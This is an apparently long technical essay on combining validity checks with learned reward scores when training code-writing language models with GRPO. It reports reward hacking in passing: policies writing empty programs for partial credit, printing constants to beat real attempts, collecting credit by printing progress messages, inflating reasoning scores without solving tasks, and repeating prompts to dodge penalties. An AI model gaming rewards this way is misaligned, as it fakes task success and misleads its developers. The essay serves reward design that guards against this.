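Wang and colleagues address this with Tree-sitter, a parser that carries on after an error and marks the damaged parts of the tree. They divide the program into units such as function definitions, assignments and return statements, and count a unit as valid if it contains no marked error. The syntax score is

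r_syntax = (total length of the valid units) / (total length of all units)

with length measured in tokens. Suppose that a 60-token function contains five statements of 10 tokens each, and one statement lacks a bracket. The function as a whole contains the error, so it counts as invalid too. The valid units add up to 40 tokens out of 110, and the score is 0.36. Units overlap, so a single error costs more than the length of its own statement. Program A would get little or nothing, because its only statement contains the error.

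This score measures how much of a program is well formed. It is useful as a training signal but doesn't show that the program can run. For evaluation, Wang and colleagues use a strict parser that accepts or rejects the whole program.

### What graded scores gain

Graded scores help most when nearly every program fails, because a pass-or-fail reward then gives the policy nothing to learn from. Suppose one program in a group of eight runs but prints a wrong answer, and the other seven don't compile. On Jing and colleagues' scale, the program that runs scores 0.10 and the others score 0, so the program that runs gets an advantage of +2.65.

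Wang and colleagues measured how often groups were uninformative, meaning the standard deviation of their rewards was below 0.01. With a pass-or-fail reward, 66% of groups were uninformative on average. Scoring by the share of tests passed lowered this to 43%, and adding the syntax score and a runtime check lowered it to 26%. The learned reward model AceCodeRM left only 14% of groups uninformative, though some of the differences in its scores will be wrong.

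The gain in solved problems was smaller. In otherwise identical runs, the policy solved 48.4% of problems when the reward was the share of tests passed, 49.0% with the syntax score added, 48.8% with the runtime check added and 49.7% with both. These are averages over three runs that varied by 0.2 to 0.3 points, so the 1.3-point gain from adding both is probably real. A weaker base model might gain more, since this one already solved 44.8% of the problems.

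The full method, which also rewards similarity to a reference solution, lowered the share of programs that failed to parse, crashed or timed out from 22.5% to 13.6%. The share of correct programs rose by 5.5 percentage points, and the share that ran but gave wrong answers rose by 3.4. *CodeRL* reports a similar shift at an earlier stage, where training reduced compile errors but increased runtime errors.

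Jing and colleagues started much lower, with 11.1% of tasks solved. Their full reward raised this to 54.6%, while a version without credit for partial progress reached only 39.5%. Other runs in the same study make it hard to attribute this gap to graded scores. Removing a small bonus for matching an expert's speed hurt almost as much, although the bonus has nothing to do with broken code. A plain pass-or-fail reward reached 50.0% and left fewer programs that failed to compile or run, 60 against 90 for the full reward. The comparison used one random seed, and Jing and colleagues say it can't show which parts of the reward are necessary.

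The evidence from Sijwali and Saha, who call their study a pilot, is weaker still. They evaluated a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 20 problems. After training with partial credit, 60% of its programs parsed, up from 45%, a gain of three programs. It passed at least one test on one problem. Two other training runs ended at 15% and 25% of programs parsing. They haven't yet compared partial credit with a pass-or-fail reward under the same conditions.

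A step in a graded reward also stops helping once every program reaches it. Ouyang and colleagues found that a reward for extractable code quickly approached its maximum while the reward for passing tests stayed near zero. After that, the extraction check hardly distinguished between answers.

### What graded scores risk

A policy that gets partial credit for passing syntax and runtime checks may learn to pass them without solving the task. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues tried rewarding programs that ran without errors but gave wrong output, and found that models were very likely to exploit this, for example by writing empty programs. An empty Python file parses, compiles, loads and runs to the end. The researchers went back to a reward of 1 for a correct program and 0 for anything else.

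Sijwali and Saha's scale can reward a policy more for giving up on hard problems than for trying to solve them. Suppose 10% of the policy's programs pass, 40% print a wrong answer and half crash. These attempts earn an average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.44, while a program that just prints 0 earns 0.6, even if it passes no test.

Giving failures negative scores doesn't solve this. On *CodeRL*'s scale, the same attempts average −0.32, while printing 0 scores −0.30. The result depends on the size of the steps relative to the reward for a correct program. Jing and colleagues keep the steps small. If a correct program typically scores 0.8 on their scale, real attempts average about 0.15, more than the 0.10 for printing 0. But if correct programs are slow and score only the minimum of 0.15, the average falls to 0.08, below the score for printing 0.

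Runtime evidence of progress is less reliable when the policy being scored produces it. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025), programs load data, train a model and save its predictions. A program that fails completely scores −10, and the harness adds 0.1 for each progress message, such as "loaded data", that it finds in the program's output. A separate copy of the language model inserts the print statements that produce these messages. If the policy wrote them itself, it could collect the credit by printing every message without doing the work.

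## Ways to combine a validity check with a learned score

During training, the reward model gives each program a learned score, s, and the validity check marks it as a pass or fail. GRPO needs a single reward per program, so the developer has to choose a rule for combining the two results. The four common rules all leave a valid program's score unchanged, but they differ in how they score a broken program.

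| Rule | Reward for valid code | Reward for broken code |
|---|---|---|
| Discard | s | None, because the answer leaves the group |
| Floor | s | F, a fixed low number |
| Gate | s | 0 |
| Penalty | s | s − λ, where λ is a fixed amount |

If v is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the gate's formula is r = v × s and the penalty's is r = s − λ(1 − v).

### The four rules on one group

Take four of the earlier versions of `total`, with the same invented scores. The correct version scores 6, program A (missing bracket) 5, program D (runs but returns the wrong number) 4, and program B (crashes on a misspelled name) 3. The check parses each program and calls it with n = 4, so A and B fail. With a floor of 1 and a penalty of 4, the advantages are:

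| Program | No check | Discard | Floor | Gate | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.34 | +1.00 | +1.41 | +1.35 | +1.30 |
| A (broken) | +0.45 | none | −0.94 | −0.96 | −0.56 |
| D (wrong) | −0.45 | −1.00 | +0.47 | +0.58 | +0.56 |
| B (broken) | −1.34 | none | −0.94 | −0.96 | −1.30 |

All four rules stop the update from reinforcing program A, but discarding gives A and B no penalty. It also leaves D as the lowest-scoring answer, so the policy learns to avoid a program that at least runs. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that dividing by the standard deviation of two rewards leaves only the sign of their difference, so D would get −1.00 even if it had scored 5.9. Discarding is better kept for failures caused by the sandbox.

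A gate gives broken programs a score of 0, which works as a floor only if valid programs score above 0. Bradley–Terry scores don't guarantee that. Subtracting 5 from all four scores leaves the reward model exactly as accurate, but the scores become 1, 0, −1 and −2, which the gate changes to 1, 0, −1 and 0. Program D runs but gets an advantage of −1.41, while both broken programs get 0, so the gate now favours them over D.

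A floor fails in the same way if F is too high. *From Reasoning to Code* (2025) trains a policy to write Prolog, a logic programming language, with fixed rewards of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and −0.5 for a syntax error. If a program that runs has probability p of being correct, its average reward is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is higher than −0.5 only if p is above 0.25. On harder problems, the policy gets a higher average reward by writing something that doesn't parse. The policy still finished above its starting point in four of the five settings reported, so this incentive doesn't seem to have ruined training, but there is no obvious reason to create it.

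A floor discards the learned scores of broken programs, so two broken programs, A and B, get the same advantage, whereas with a penalty A still gets a higher advantage than B because its learned score is higher.

Keeping the learned score when a program fails the check has some merit. Program A is one character away from being correct, and if the check made a mistake, the learned score still contains useful information. But a reward model's ranking of broken programs is probably the least reliable part of its output, since its training pairs may never compare two broken programs. A penalty also has to be larger than the broken program's lead, whereas a sufficiently low floor works however high the learned score was.

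In GRPO, subtracting λ from the reward of every broken program is the same as adding λ to the reward of every valid one, because adding a constant to all the rewards has no effect on training. A penalty is therefore a weighted sum of the learned score and the check's result. Masud and colleagues found that fixed weighted sums were common in the work they surveyed, and advise against sums in which a high proxy score can make up for failed execution. They recommend making correctness a constraint instead, as a gate does.

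### When every program in the group is broken

Suppose a group contains three broken programs with learned scores of 5, 3 and 1. A penalty of 4 changes these to 1, −1 and −3. The mean falls by 4 as well, from 3 to −1, so each program is exactly as far from the mean as before:

(s_i − λ) − (mean of s − λ) = s_i − mean of s

The standard deviation doesn't change either, so the advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22 with or without the penalty, however large it is. The policy learns to write more programs like the highest-scoring broken one. This is reward leakage, where learned reward reinforces broken code even though the check correctly identified every failure.

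A common floor changes all three scores to 1, so every advantage is 0 and the group affects the policy only through the KL penalty. A gate has the same effect by setting all three scores to 0, and discarding leaves the group empty.

The penalty cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so changing the denominator doesn't restore it. PPO's baseline comes from a separate network, so the penalty doesn't cancel automatically. However, if that network learns to account for broken code on a certain problem, its prediction falls by about λ and most of the penalty probably cancels anyway.

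How much this matters depends on how often every answer in a group fails. In Zhu and colleagues' runs, roughly a third of answers were invalid early in training. If those failures were spread evenly across problems, only about one in 6,600 groups of eight would consist entirely of invalid answers. In Jing and colleagues' study, 87% of programs failed to compile before training, so under the same assumption about a third of groups of eight would contain only failing programs. Both estimates of all-failing groups are too low, because failures cluster on hard problems.

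When every attempt in a group fails, giving them all the same floor keeps the policy from learning the wrong thing, but the policy also learns nothing from the group. One solution is to remove prompts that produce such groups before training starts. *AesCode* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had its starting policy make eight attempts at each prompt and kept only the prompts where some attempts succeeded and others failed. Another solution is to use different floors for different failures, as graded scales such as *CodeRL*'s do. The policy can then learn from attempts that fail in different ways, without using the learned score.

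### CodeScaler's filter

Zhu and colleagues use a floor of 0, and make sure that every valid program scores above it. Their method has four steps:

1. A script looks for a single, well-defined code block in the response. It rejects responses that split the program into several fragments, which the policy writes mostly in the early stages of training.
2. A parser tries to build a syntax tree from the code.
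3. If either step fails, the script replaces the code with an empty string, and the reward is 0.
4. Otherwise the reward model gives the code a score z, and the reward is ln(1 + e^z).

Responses with several blocks stay in their group with a reward of 0, so this is a floor and not the discard rule, even though the paper describes them as "discarded".

The last step uses the softplus function, which is positive for every z and always increases with z. Valid programs therefore keep their order, and all of them score above broken code. High scores hardly change. CodeScaler's average for correct programs stays at 10.94, and its average for incorrect ones rises from 3.77 to 3.79. Lower scores change more, with a score of 0 becoming 0.69.

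For negative scores, the function still ranks valid programs above broken ones, but the gap can be tiny. A score of −5 becomes about 0.007, barely more than a broken program gets. In a group with a correct program at 10.94, a valid program at −5 and a broken one, the last two get advantages of −0.706 and −0.708, so training gives the policy almost no incentive to favor the one that parses.

This changes if the whole group scores badly. With seven valid programs at −5 and one broken program, the rewards differ by only 0.007, but dividing by the standard deviation gives −2.65 for the broken program and +0.38 for each of the others. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) analyses the same effect in a policy that recommends items, where the reward depends on how many responders named an item. A single responder's vote could count as much as 40 votes. One run diverged after about 850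 steps, though another with a control on length trained normally. For broken code, enlarging the difference is mostly helpful because the broken program has the lower reward.

The gaps between broken, incorrect and correct programs also depend on where the reward model puts its zero. CodeScaler's averages leave a gap of about 3.8 between broken and incorrect programs and another 7.1 between incorrect and correct ones, which seems reasonable. But a version that scored every program 10 points lower would have had the same training loss. Its correct programs would average around 0.94, which becomes 1.27, and its incorrect ones around −6.23, which becomes 0.002, so a typical incorrect program would get about the same reward as a broken one.

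*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) controls the distances more directly. It sorts answers by whether a verifier accepts them and rescales the reward model's scores so that each class stays within its own band. In groups with both right and wrong answers, the reward model ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one 79% of the time on average. The median was 92%, so the reward model must have done much worse in some groups, where the bands keep its scores from overriding the verifier's result.

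Giving broken code a band of scores would bring back the problem with groups in which every program is broken. However narrow the band is, GRPO would scale up the differences within it and again give the best-looking broken program a positive advantage. A developer can avoid this by using a floor, which gives every broken program the same score.

CodeScaler's other limit is that it parses programs without running them. Program B crashes on every call but keeps its learned score because it parses. A program that imports a nonexistent library keeps its score for the same reason. The filter removes all code that doesn't parse and leaves other broken code to the reward model. This tradeoff is deliberate, since the method is designed for training without a sandbox.

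### How much the filter helped

Zhu and colleagues tested these steps on SkyworkRM, the general-purpose reward model that had produced their weakest policy. In separate runs, they trained the 8-billion-parameter policy on SkyworkRM's raw scores, on SkyworkRM's scores with the filter and the softplus function applied, and on CodeScaler's scores with both applied. Three of the four test sets contain contest problems, while MBPP contains short, basic Python tasks. The figures are percentages of attempts that solved the problem.

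| Test set | SkyworkRM | SkyworkRM with both steps | CodeScaler with both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 18.50 | 20.74 | 24.80 |
| CodeContests | 23.22 | 27.45 | 33.94 |
| MBPP | 67.59 | 69.79 | 75.90 |
| CodeForces | 8.00 | 10.00 | 19.61 |
| Average | 29.33 | 32.00 | 38.56 |

The two steps improved every result, by 2.67 points on average. Since the reward model was the same, its ability to judge code can't explain the gain. Some of SkyworkRM's poor results therefore came from how training used its scores.

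But the better reward model added another 6.56 points, more than twice as much. Even with both steps, SkyworkRM scored below AceCodeRM with neither, and well below unit tests. A filter can prevent code that doesn't parse from scoring highly, but it doesn't make the reward model's scores for the remaining programs more accurate.

The experiment tested the filter and softplus together, so their separate effects are unknown. I suspect the filter matters more, because softplus hardly changes scores above about 3. But SkyworkRM's scores may lie in a different range from CodeScaler's, and if many are negative, softplus also changes the spacing between the scores of valid programs. Training on SkyworkRM's scores with the filter and a fixed low score for invalid programs, but without softplus, would separate the two effects.

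There is also no run of CodeScaler without the steps. A reward model trained on thousands of failed programs may need a filter less than SkyworkRM does, but it may need one just as much if few of those programs were broken.

### Paying for quality only when the code works

A gate can also depend on a much stricter check than parsing. *ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is designed to reward a policy for the quality of the reasoning it writes before its program. A language model wrote improved and degraded versions of pieces of reasoning, varying their factual accuracy, logical rigour and coherence. A reward model trained on the resulting pairs gives each new piece of reasoning a score between 0 and 1.

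The total reward has three parts:

R = R_format + R_tests + (R_process if R_tests = 1, otherwise 0)

R_format is 1 if the response has the right structure, R_tests is 1 if the program passes every test, and R_process is the score for the reasoning. A well-formatted response gets a total reward of 1 if its program fails any test, regardless of its reasoning score, and between 2 and 3 if its program passes them all.

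Groups in which every program passes are wasted under a pass-or-fail reward. With the gate, the policy can still learn from them which answers had the better reasoning.

Fan and colleagues then relaxed the gate in two ways. The first version added the reasoning score to every response. The second multiplied the score by the share of tests the program passed, so a program that passed 60% of them earned 60% of its reasoning score. Over the first 500 training steps, both did worse on LiveCodeBench than the strict gate, and simple addition did worst. The reasoning score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps with simple addition, while the policy's ability to solve problems stagnated. With the strict gate, the score rose slowly and stayed moderate, and the policy kept improving.

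I think the most informative part of this result is that simple addition never puts a failing program above a passing one, so that wasn't the trouble. At worst the two tie, when the failing program's reasoning scores 1 and the passing program's scores 0. For example, a failing program with near-perfect reasoning gets 1.95, and a passing one with poor reasoning gets 2.20.

Simple addition works like a fixed penalty of 1 on every failing program, and that penalty cancels when the whole group fails. The reasoning score alone then determines the advantages, and the policy can raise it without solving the problem. Fan and colleagues give a related explanation, that the reasoning scores of incorrect programs are noisy and easy to exploit. They don't report how many groups failed completely, so the cancellation is a plausible but undemonstrated mechanism.

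The strict gate gave the best results overall. A 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 50.4% across several sets of programming problems before training, 54.9% after training on tests and format alone, and 58.5% with the gated reasoning score.

A gate gives no signal when every program fails, so it combines naturally with graded floors. Fan and colleagues tested this combination using *CodeRL*'s four values, in runs of 400 steps. On LiveCodeBench, the graded scale alone reached 24.1%, the gate alone 25.3%, and the two together 27.1%. The gain came from the easier problems. On the hard ones, the gate alone solved 9.7%, while the combination solved 6.9%, no more than the policy had solved before training.

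*Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025) combines both ideas in one rule, but scores speed instead of reasoning. Only a program that passes all its tests gets a speed score, which is based on how fast it runs compared with the other correct programs in its group. A program that fails a test gets 0, one without the function that the tests call gets −0.5, and a response in the wrong format gets −1.5.

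These gates need tests, which many developers who use reward models lack. Without tests, a gate can check only whether the code parses or runs. Broken code then doesn't receive the learned score, but a program that runs and gives wrong results still does.

### Code judged by its appearance

For web pages, a model usually computes the learned score from screenshots, and the natural validity check is whether the page renders. *ReLook* takes several screenshots over time and gives a reward of 0 if any required screenshot is invalid because the page failed to render or took too long. Otherwise, the reward is the page's visual score.

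A single gate is awkward when a page must meet many requirements and not all of them apply to every page. Gao and colleagues train policies to write slides, posters and dashboards in HTML, using seven scores. Six come from automatic checks of whether the page renders, whether the required text is present, whether everything fits on the canvas, whether tables and charts contain the right data, where the text sits, and how the page uses empty space. For the seventh, a vision-language model answers about 14 yes-or-no questions about the page's design.

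The automatic checks catch failures that judging appearance alone misses. Of 300 test prompts, 89 required a chart or a table. The original 8-billion-parameter model produced a working chart for 73 of these. After training that rewarded visual similarity to a reference image, it produced only 8 and mostly drew static imitations instead. The model trained with the full set of checks produced working charts for 80.

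A poster that doesn't need a chart shouldn't lose points for not having one. Gao and colleagues therefore record a failed check as 0 and an irrelevant one as "not applicable". They record technical faults, such as a judge timing out, separately. They compute advantages for each check using only the pages it applies to, then average each page's advantages over its applicable checks.

Confusing these outcomes can teach the policy to avoid pages that the judge never scored. Suppose four pages render properly, and the visual judge gives three of them 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 but times out on the fourth. If the timeout counts as 0, the fourth page gets an advantage of −1.52 for its design, far below the −0.17 of the lowest-scored page. Leaving the fourth page out of this comparison gives the others advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22, and the fourth is neither rewarded nor penalized for its design.

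The opposite mistake is to count every check as "not applicable" when a page fails to render. The page then drops out of the group, as under the discard rule, and the policy never learns to avoid blank pages. Gao and colleagues instead give empty pages and pages that fail to render a 0 for execution, and don't run the later checks on them.

The check on text position applies only if some of the page's text matches the reference, so it seems to skip a page with none of the right text. The separate check for required text should still catch that page, but a developer who uses fewer checks might miss it.

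Less serious errors get partial credit. A page with N uncaught JavaScript errors scores e^(−0.4N) for execution, so one error gives 0.67 and three give 0.30. Partial credit is sensible for a page that still displays properly, but averaging weakens the penalty. If one page in a group of eight has errors and the other seven have none, its execution advantage is −2.65. Averaged over seven applicable checks, this lowers the total by only 0.38, which a better design can easily offset. For these errors, the method is closer to the weighted sums that Masud and colleagues warn about than to a gate.

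Computing advantages separately for each check improved appearance. The policy scored 75.80% for visual quality, compared with 70.68% when Gao and colleagues combined all the scores first, while its results on text, boundaries and charts hardly changed. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how inapplicable checks were handled. It also provides little evidence about broken pages, because the execution score was already close to its maximum before reinforcement learning began.

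## Scaling the penalty to the rewards in the batch

In the comparison of the four rules, a penalty of 4 pushed program A below program D because the learned scores lay between 3 and 6. If all four scores were ten times larger, the same penalty would leave A ahead of D, at 46 against 40. If they were ten times smaller, the penalty would be more than thirteen times the gap between the highest and lowest scores. A developer who subtracts a penalty therefore has to choose its size, λ, to suit the reward model's scores. One way is to measure the scores in each batch and set λ to a multiple of the result.

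### Why a fixed penalty is unreliable

The range of scores varies a lot between reward models. The one that Fan and colleagues trained on reasoning gives scores between 0 and 1, so a penalty of 4 would be four times the largest possible difference between two programs. CodeScaler's scores average 10.9 for correct programs and 3.8 for incorrect ones. If it gave a broken program 10.9, the same penalty would lower that score to 6.9, which is still well above the average for incorrect programs.

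The Bradley–Terry loss ties the size of a score difference to the reward model's confidence, but that confidence depends on the training data. Zhu and colleagues found that adding irrelevant programs to CodeScaler's training pairs shifted the average score of such programs by more than 10 points. A penalty tuned on one version of the model could easily be wrong for another.

The scores' lack of a meaningful zero is a smaller problem for penalties than for gates, and it matters mainly if the developer sets the penalty based on typical scores. A penalty of half the mean score would be 1.75 when the scores are 2, 3, 4 and 5, but 51.75 when they are 102, 103, 104 and 105, even though GRPO computes the same advantages for both groups.

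Scores also change while the policy trains. Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, trained a language model with half a billion parameters to write social media posts, using similarity to successful past posts as the reward. In one group of eight posts from the first 80 steps, rewards ranged from 0.21 to 0.48. In another group from the next 20 steps, they ranged only from 0.35 to 0.38, because the model had begun to write nearly the same post every time. A fixed penalty of 0.2, one of the sizes they used, is about 0.7 times the range of the first group and almost 7 times that of the second.

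Fixed penalties work better when the developer has set the other rewards too. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) still uses *CodeRL*'s four values. In *Prompt Optimization for LLM Code Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy rewrites prompts for a separate code model and loses 2 points if the resulting code doesn't execute. Jing and colleagues set the rewards for different kinds of failure 0.05 apart. Unlike learned scores, the rewards for working programs in these schemes come from tests or measured speed, on scales the developers chose, so the developers could work out in advance how each penalty compares with those rewards.

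### The scaled rule

Let D be some measure of the size or spread of the learned scores, and c a multiplier that the developer chooses once. The reward is then

r = s for valid code

r = s − c × D for broken code

where s is the learned score. If D doubles, so does the penalty.

The developer has to calculate D from the scores before applying any penalty. Suppose D is the range (the highest score minus the lowest), c is 2, and the scores are 2, 3 and 4 for three valid programs and 5 for a broken one. The range is 3 and the penalty is 6, which lowers the broken program's score to −1. The penalised scores have a range of 5. If the developer calculated each new penalty from the previous batch's penalised scores, and the learned scores stayed the same, the penalty would rise to 10, then 18, then 34, nearly doubling each time.

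It is also better to include the broken programs' scores in D. The three valid programs' scores have a range of only 2, and that range doesn't limit how far above them a broken program might score.

### How large the multiplier must be

For every broken program in a group to rank below every valid one, the highest-scoring broken program has to fall below the lowest-scoring valid one. The condition is

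c × D > (highest broken score) − (lowest valid score)

In the example, the right-hand side is 5 − 2 = 3. When the right-hand side is negative, the reward model has already ranked the programs correctly, and any positive penalty is enough.

If the penalty is c times the range of scores in the group, any c above 1 satisfies the condition, because no two scores differ by more than the range. At c = 1, the broken program in the example would tie with the worst valid one at a score of 2.

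The standard deviation needs a larger multiplier because the range can be several times as big. To find out how many times, take n scores with standard deviation σ. Their squared distances from the mean add up to nσ². The highest and lowest scores alone contribute at least half the square of the range, which happens when the mean lies midway between them. Therefore

range² / 2 ≤ nσ², so range ≤ σ√(2n)

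and any c above √(2n) is enough. That is 4 for a group of eight and about 2.83 for a group of four. In the example σ is 1.12, so the penalty would have to be just over 3.16, slightly more than the 3 that the condition requires. (Some software divides by n − 1 instead of n when it computes the standard deviation. The limit is then √(2(n − 1)), or 3.74 for a group of eight.)

These multipliers cover the worst case. If scores follow a bell curve, the range of eight scores averages about 2.85 standard deviations, so a multiplier of 4 usually makes the penalty about 1.4 times the range.

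A broken program can rank below every valid program in its group and still get a positive advantage. For example, suppose a group of eight has one valid program with a reward of 4, one broken program with a reward of 5 and six more broken programs with rewards of 1. The range is 4, so a penalty of twice the range lowers the broken programs' rewards to −3 and −7. All seven now rank below the valid program, but the group's mean is now −5.125. The broken program at −3 therefore gets a normalized advantage of +0.58, and training makes it more likely.

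To prevent this, the penalty has to push the best-looking broken program below the group's new mean. If m of the n programs are valid, the penalty lowers that program by λ and lowers the mean by λ(n − m)/n, so only the fraction m/n of the penalty counts:

λ > (n/m) × (highest broken score − mean of all scores before the penalty)

When D is the range, any multiplier above both 1 and (n − 1)/m always satisfies this. For a group of eight, the threshold is 1.75 if four programs are valid and 7 if only one is. If no programs are valid, no multiplier is large enough, because the penalty cancels completely.

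A common floor avoids the problem because the broken programs all get the same negative advantage. A developer who prefers a penalty can raise c in groups with few valid programs. A large penalty does little harm when only one program is valid, because there are no differences between valid programs for it to obscure.

### Which statistic to use

The choice of statistic matters because the scores have no natural zero. The table gives the four statistics for the scores in the example, then for the same scores lowered by 3.5 and by 10. GRPO computes the same advantages from all three sets, so a good statistic should have the same value for each.

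| D | Scores 2, 3, 4, 5 | All lower by 3.5 | All lower by 10 | Multiplier that always suffices for ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.5 | 0 | −6.5 | None |
| Mean absolute value | 3.5 | 1 | 6.5 | Above n |
| Standard deviation | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 | Above √(2n) |
| Range | 3 | 3 | 3 | Above 1 |

The mean is the worst choice, because the penalty disappears when the mean is zero and raises the score when it is negative. In the last set, the broken program has a learned score of −5, and subtracting 2 × (−6.5) raises it to +8, so the policy gets a large bonus for code that doesn't work. The mean needs some care even when scores can't be negative. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) divides the standard deviation of rewards by their mean to measure how evenly a policy serves different groups of people. Its rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the method still needed safeguards for means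 close to zero.

The mean can also stay almost the same when the spread changes. In Krishnan and Evans's two groups, the range of rewards was one-ninth as large in the second group as in the first, while the mean only fell from 0.364 to 0.360. A penalty proportional to the mean would have barely changed, so it would have become far too large for the second group.

Taking absolute values before averaging keeps the penalty from becoming a bonus, but its size still depends on where zero falls on the reward model's scale. For the scores moved down by 3.5, twice the mean absolute value is only 2, too little to put the broken program last. A multiplier above the group size n always puts it last, because the range of the scores can't exceed the sum of their absolute values, but the penalty can then be very large. With half of a group of eight correct, CodeScaler's averages give a mean absolute value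 of about 7.4. Eight times that is 59, more than eight times the gap between its average scores for correct and incorrect programs.

*Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares dividing advantages by the mean absolute value with dividing them by a standard deviation on eight logic problems, and finds broadly similar results. That doesn't make the two interchangeable for scaling a penalty. Dividing every advantage in a group by the same positive number changes the size of the update but not the signs or proportions of the advantages, while subtracting a penalty from only some programs' rewards can change how the programs rank.

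Adding the same constant to every score changes neither the range nor the standard deviation, and multiplying the scores by a positive factor multiplies both by that factor. The range gives the simplest guarantee, but it depends on only the highest and lowest scores. Adding a second broken program with a score of −40 to the example would raise the range from 3 to 45, even though a penalty just above 3 would still be enough. The standard deviation would also rise, to about 17.4, so using it would only partly solve the problem.

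A developer can also calculate the penalty directly from the scores instead of using a statistic. Once the checks have run, subtracting the lowest valid score from the highest broken score and adding a small margin gives the smallest penalty that ranks every broken program below every valid one. Broken programs with unusually low scores don't affect this penalty, but a very low valid score still inflates it. In that case, it may be better to let a broken program outrank one very low-scoring valid program than to impose a huge penalty on the whole group.

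All these rules need a small minimum penalty. If the reward model gives a broken program and three valid ones the same score, the range and the standard deviation are zero, and so is the penalty. Since GRPO divides by the standard deviation, even a penalty of 0.01 gives the broken program an advantage of −1.73.

### Batch or group

GRPO compares programs only within a group, so it is natural to compute D within each group too. Suppose the reward model tends to score answers to one problem higher than answers to another, and a batch contains one group with scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5 and another with scores of 22, 23, 24 and 25. Each group has a range of 3, but the batch has a range of 23. Twice the batch range is 46, more than 15 times what the condition requires in either group.

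A group of four or eight scores gives only a rough estimate of the spread, so two problems with similar answers could get quite different penalties by chance. A compromise is to subtract each group's mean from its scores, then compute the spread over the whole batch. In the example, this again gives a range of 3, and both groups get the same penalty.

For the standard deviation, the multiplier that always suffices is √(2n), which grows with the number of scores n. It is about 45 for a batch with eight programs for each of 128 problems, but that many scores from a bell curve typically span only about 6.5 standard deviations. With batch statistics, it therefore makes more sense to pick a moderate multiplier and log how often a broken program still outranks a valid one. The batch range is safer because it is at least as large as every group's range, but it often makes the penalty larger than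 necessary.

A batch statistic fits PPO better, since it doesn't compare answers within a group and implementations often normalise advantages across the batch.

### When the penalty is too large

A huge multiplier removes the need to worry about the condition, but it has a drawback, which the example shows. The columns give the advantages of the three valid programs and the broken one, and the last gives the gap between the best and worst valid programs.

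| Penalty | Valid, 2 | Valid, 3 | Valid, 4 | Broken, 5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.34 | −0.45 | +0.45 | +1.34 | 1.79 |
| 1.1 × range | −0.75 | +0.36 | +1.47 | −1.08 | 2.21 |
| 2 × range | 0.00 | +0.53 | +1.07 | −1.60 | 1.07 |
| 10 × range | +0.49 | +0.58 | +0.66 | −1.73 | 0.16 |

Raising the penalty from twice to ten times the range hardly changes the broken program's advantage, which can't fall below −√3 (about −1.73) in a group of four. The larger penalty mostly raises the standard deviation, and GRPO divides each reward's difference from the mean by it. The gap in advantage between the best and worst valid programs shrinks from 1.07 to 0.16, so the policy learns very little about which valid programs are better.

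The worst valid program's advantage also changes sign. Training makes that program less likely when the penalty is just above the range, but when the penalty is ten times the range, training reinforces it almost as strongly as the best program. If the worst valid program is wrong, like D, a single broken program in the group is enough for training to reinforce it at the larger penalty.

Krishnan and Evans cut off advantages beyond 3 in either direction, but this doesn't help in a group of eight, where the largest possible advantage is √7, or about 2.65.

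*The Overthinker's DIET* (2025) describes the same effect for a penalty on long answers. If a developer adds a weighted penalty to the reward before GRPO normalises the sum, the weight appears in the numerator and, through the standard deviation, in the denominator. When the penalty accounts for most of the spread in the sum, the weights cancel, and raising the weight no longer strengthens the penalty. The paper's solution is to normalise the reward and the penalty separately, then apply the weight.

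For broken code, this means computing one set of advantages from the learned scores and another from the check results, then adding them with a weight w on the second. In the example, the check alone gives each valid program an advantage of +0.58 and the broken one −1.73. With w = 2, the totals are −0.19, +0.71 and +1.60 for the valid programs and −2.12 for the broken one. The gap between the best and worst valid programs stays at 1.79 for any w.

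This version adapts to the scores' scale without an explicit D. Normalised learned scores span at most √(2n), and the normalised check separates valid from broken programs by at least 2. Any weight w above √(n/2), which is 2 for a group of eight, therefore ranks every broken program below every valid one. If every program passes or every program fails, the ranking depends only on the learned scores. Training therefore still reinforces the highest-scoring program in an all-broken group, as it does under an ordinary penalty.

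A very large weight is still harmful. With w = 10, the valid programs get +4.43, +5.33 and +6.22, so most of the update raises the probability of all three together. Optimisers that rescale updates, such as Adam, would then shrink the part that distinguishes between the three programs.

### Separate and stacked penalties

A developer may want to penalise syntax errors more heavily than crashes, but a single multiplier leaves the broken programs in the order of their learned scores. Suppose two valid programs score 2 and 3, a program that crashes scores 4, and one that doesn't parse scores 5. Subtracting 1.1 times the range from both broken programs' scores, then standardising the batch to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, gives −1.40 for the program that crashes and only −0.18 for the one that doesn't parse.

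To guarantee that this order is reversed, the two multipliers must differ by more than 1, for the same reason that the smaller one must exceed 1. With 1.1 for crashes and 2.2 for syntax errors, the program that crashes gets −0.19 and the one that doesn't parse gets −1.53. This also narrows the gap between the two valid programs from 1.22 to 0.58. Each further level, such as one for responses without any code, would need at least another full range of penalty and narrow the gap again.

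It isn't obvious that the stricter order is worth this, since a program that doesn't parse may be closer to correct than one that crashes. Separate multipliers are most useful when every program in a group fails, because they don't cancel if some programs crash and others don't parse. (Timeouts need separate treatment.)

Each program should incur a penalty only for the first check it fails, whatever the multipliers are. Otherwise one missing bracket would count twice, as a syntax error and as a failure to run.

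Krishnan and Evans describe a system in which stacked penalties could outweigh the rewards. It subtracted points for copying the prompt, for posts that resembled each other, for repetition within a post, for suspicious patterns and for empty responses. Typical rewards were between 0.1 and 0.8, but the penalties could total 2.8. The model began repeating its prompts, then its system prompt (the standing instructions it received with every task), then other familiar text. Krishnan and Evans conclude that it had learned to avoid penalties instead of writing good posts. They cut the penalties by 60–75%, which lowered the largest possible total to 0.85, and recommend that stacked penalties never exceed half of a typical positive reward.

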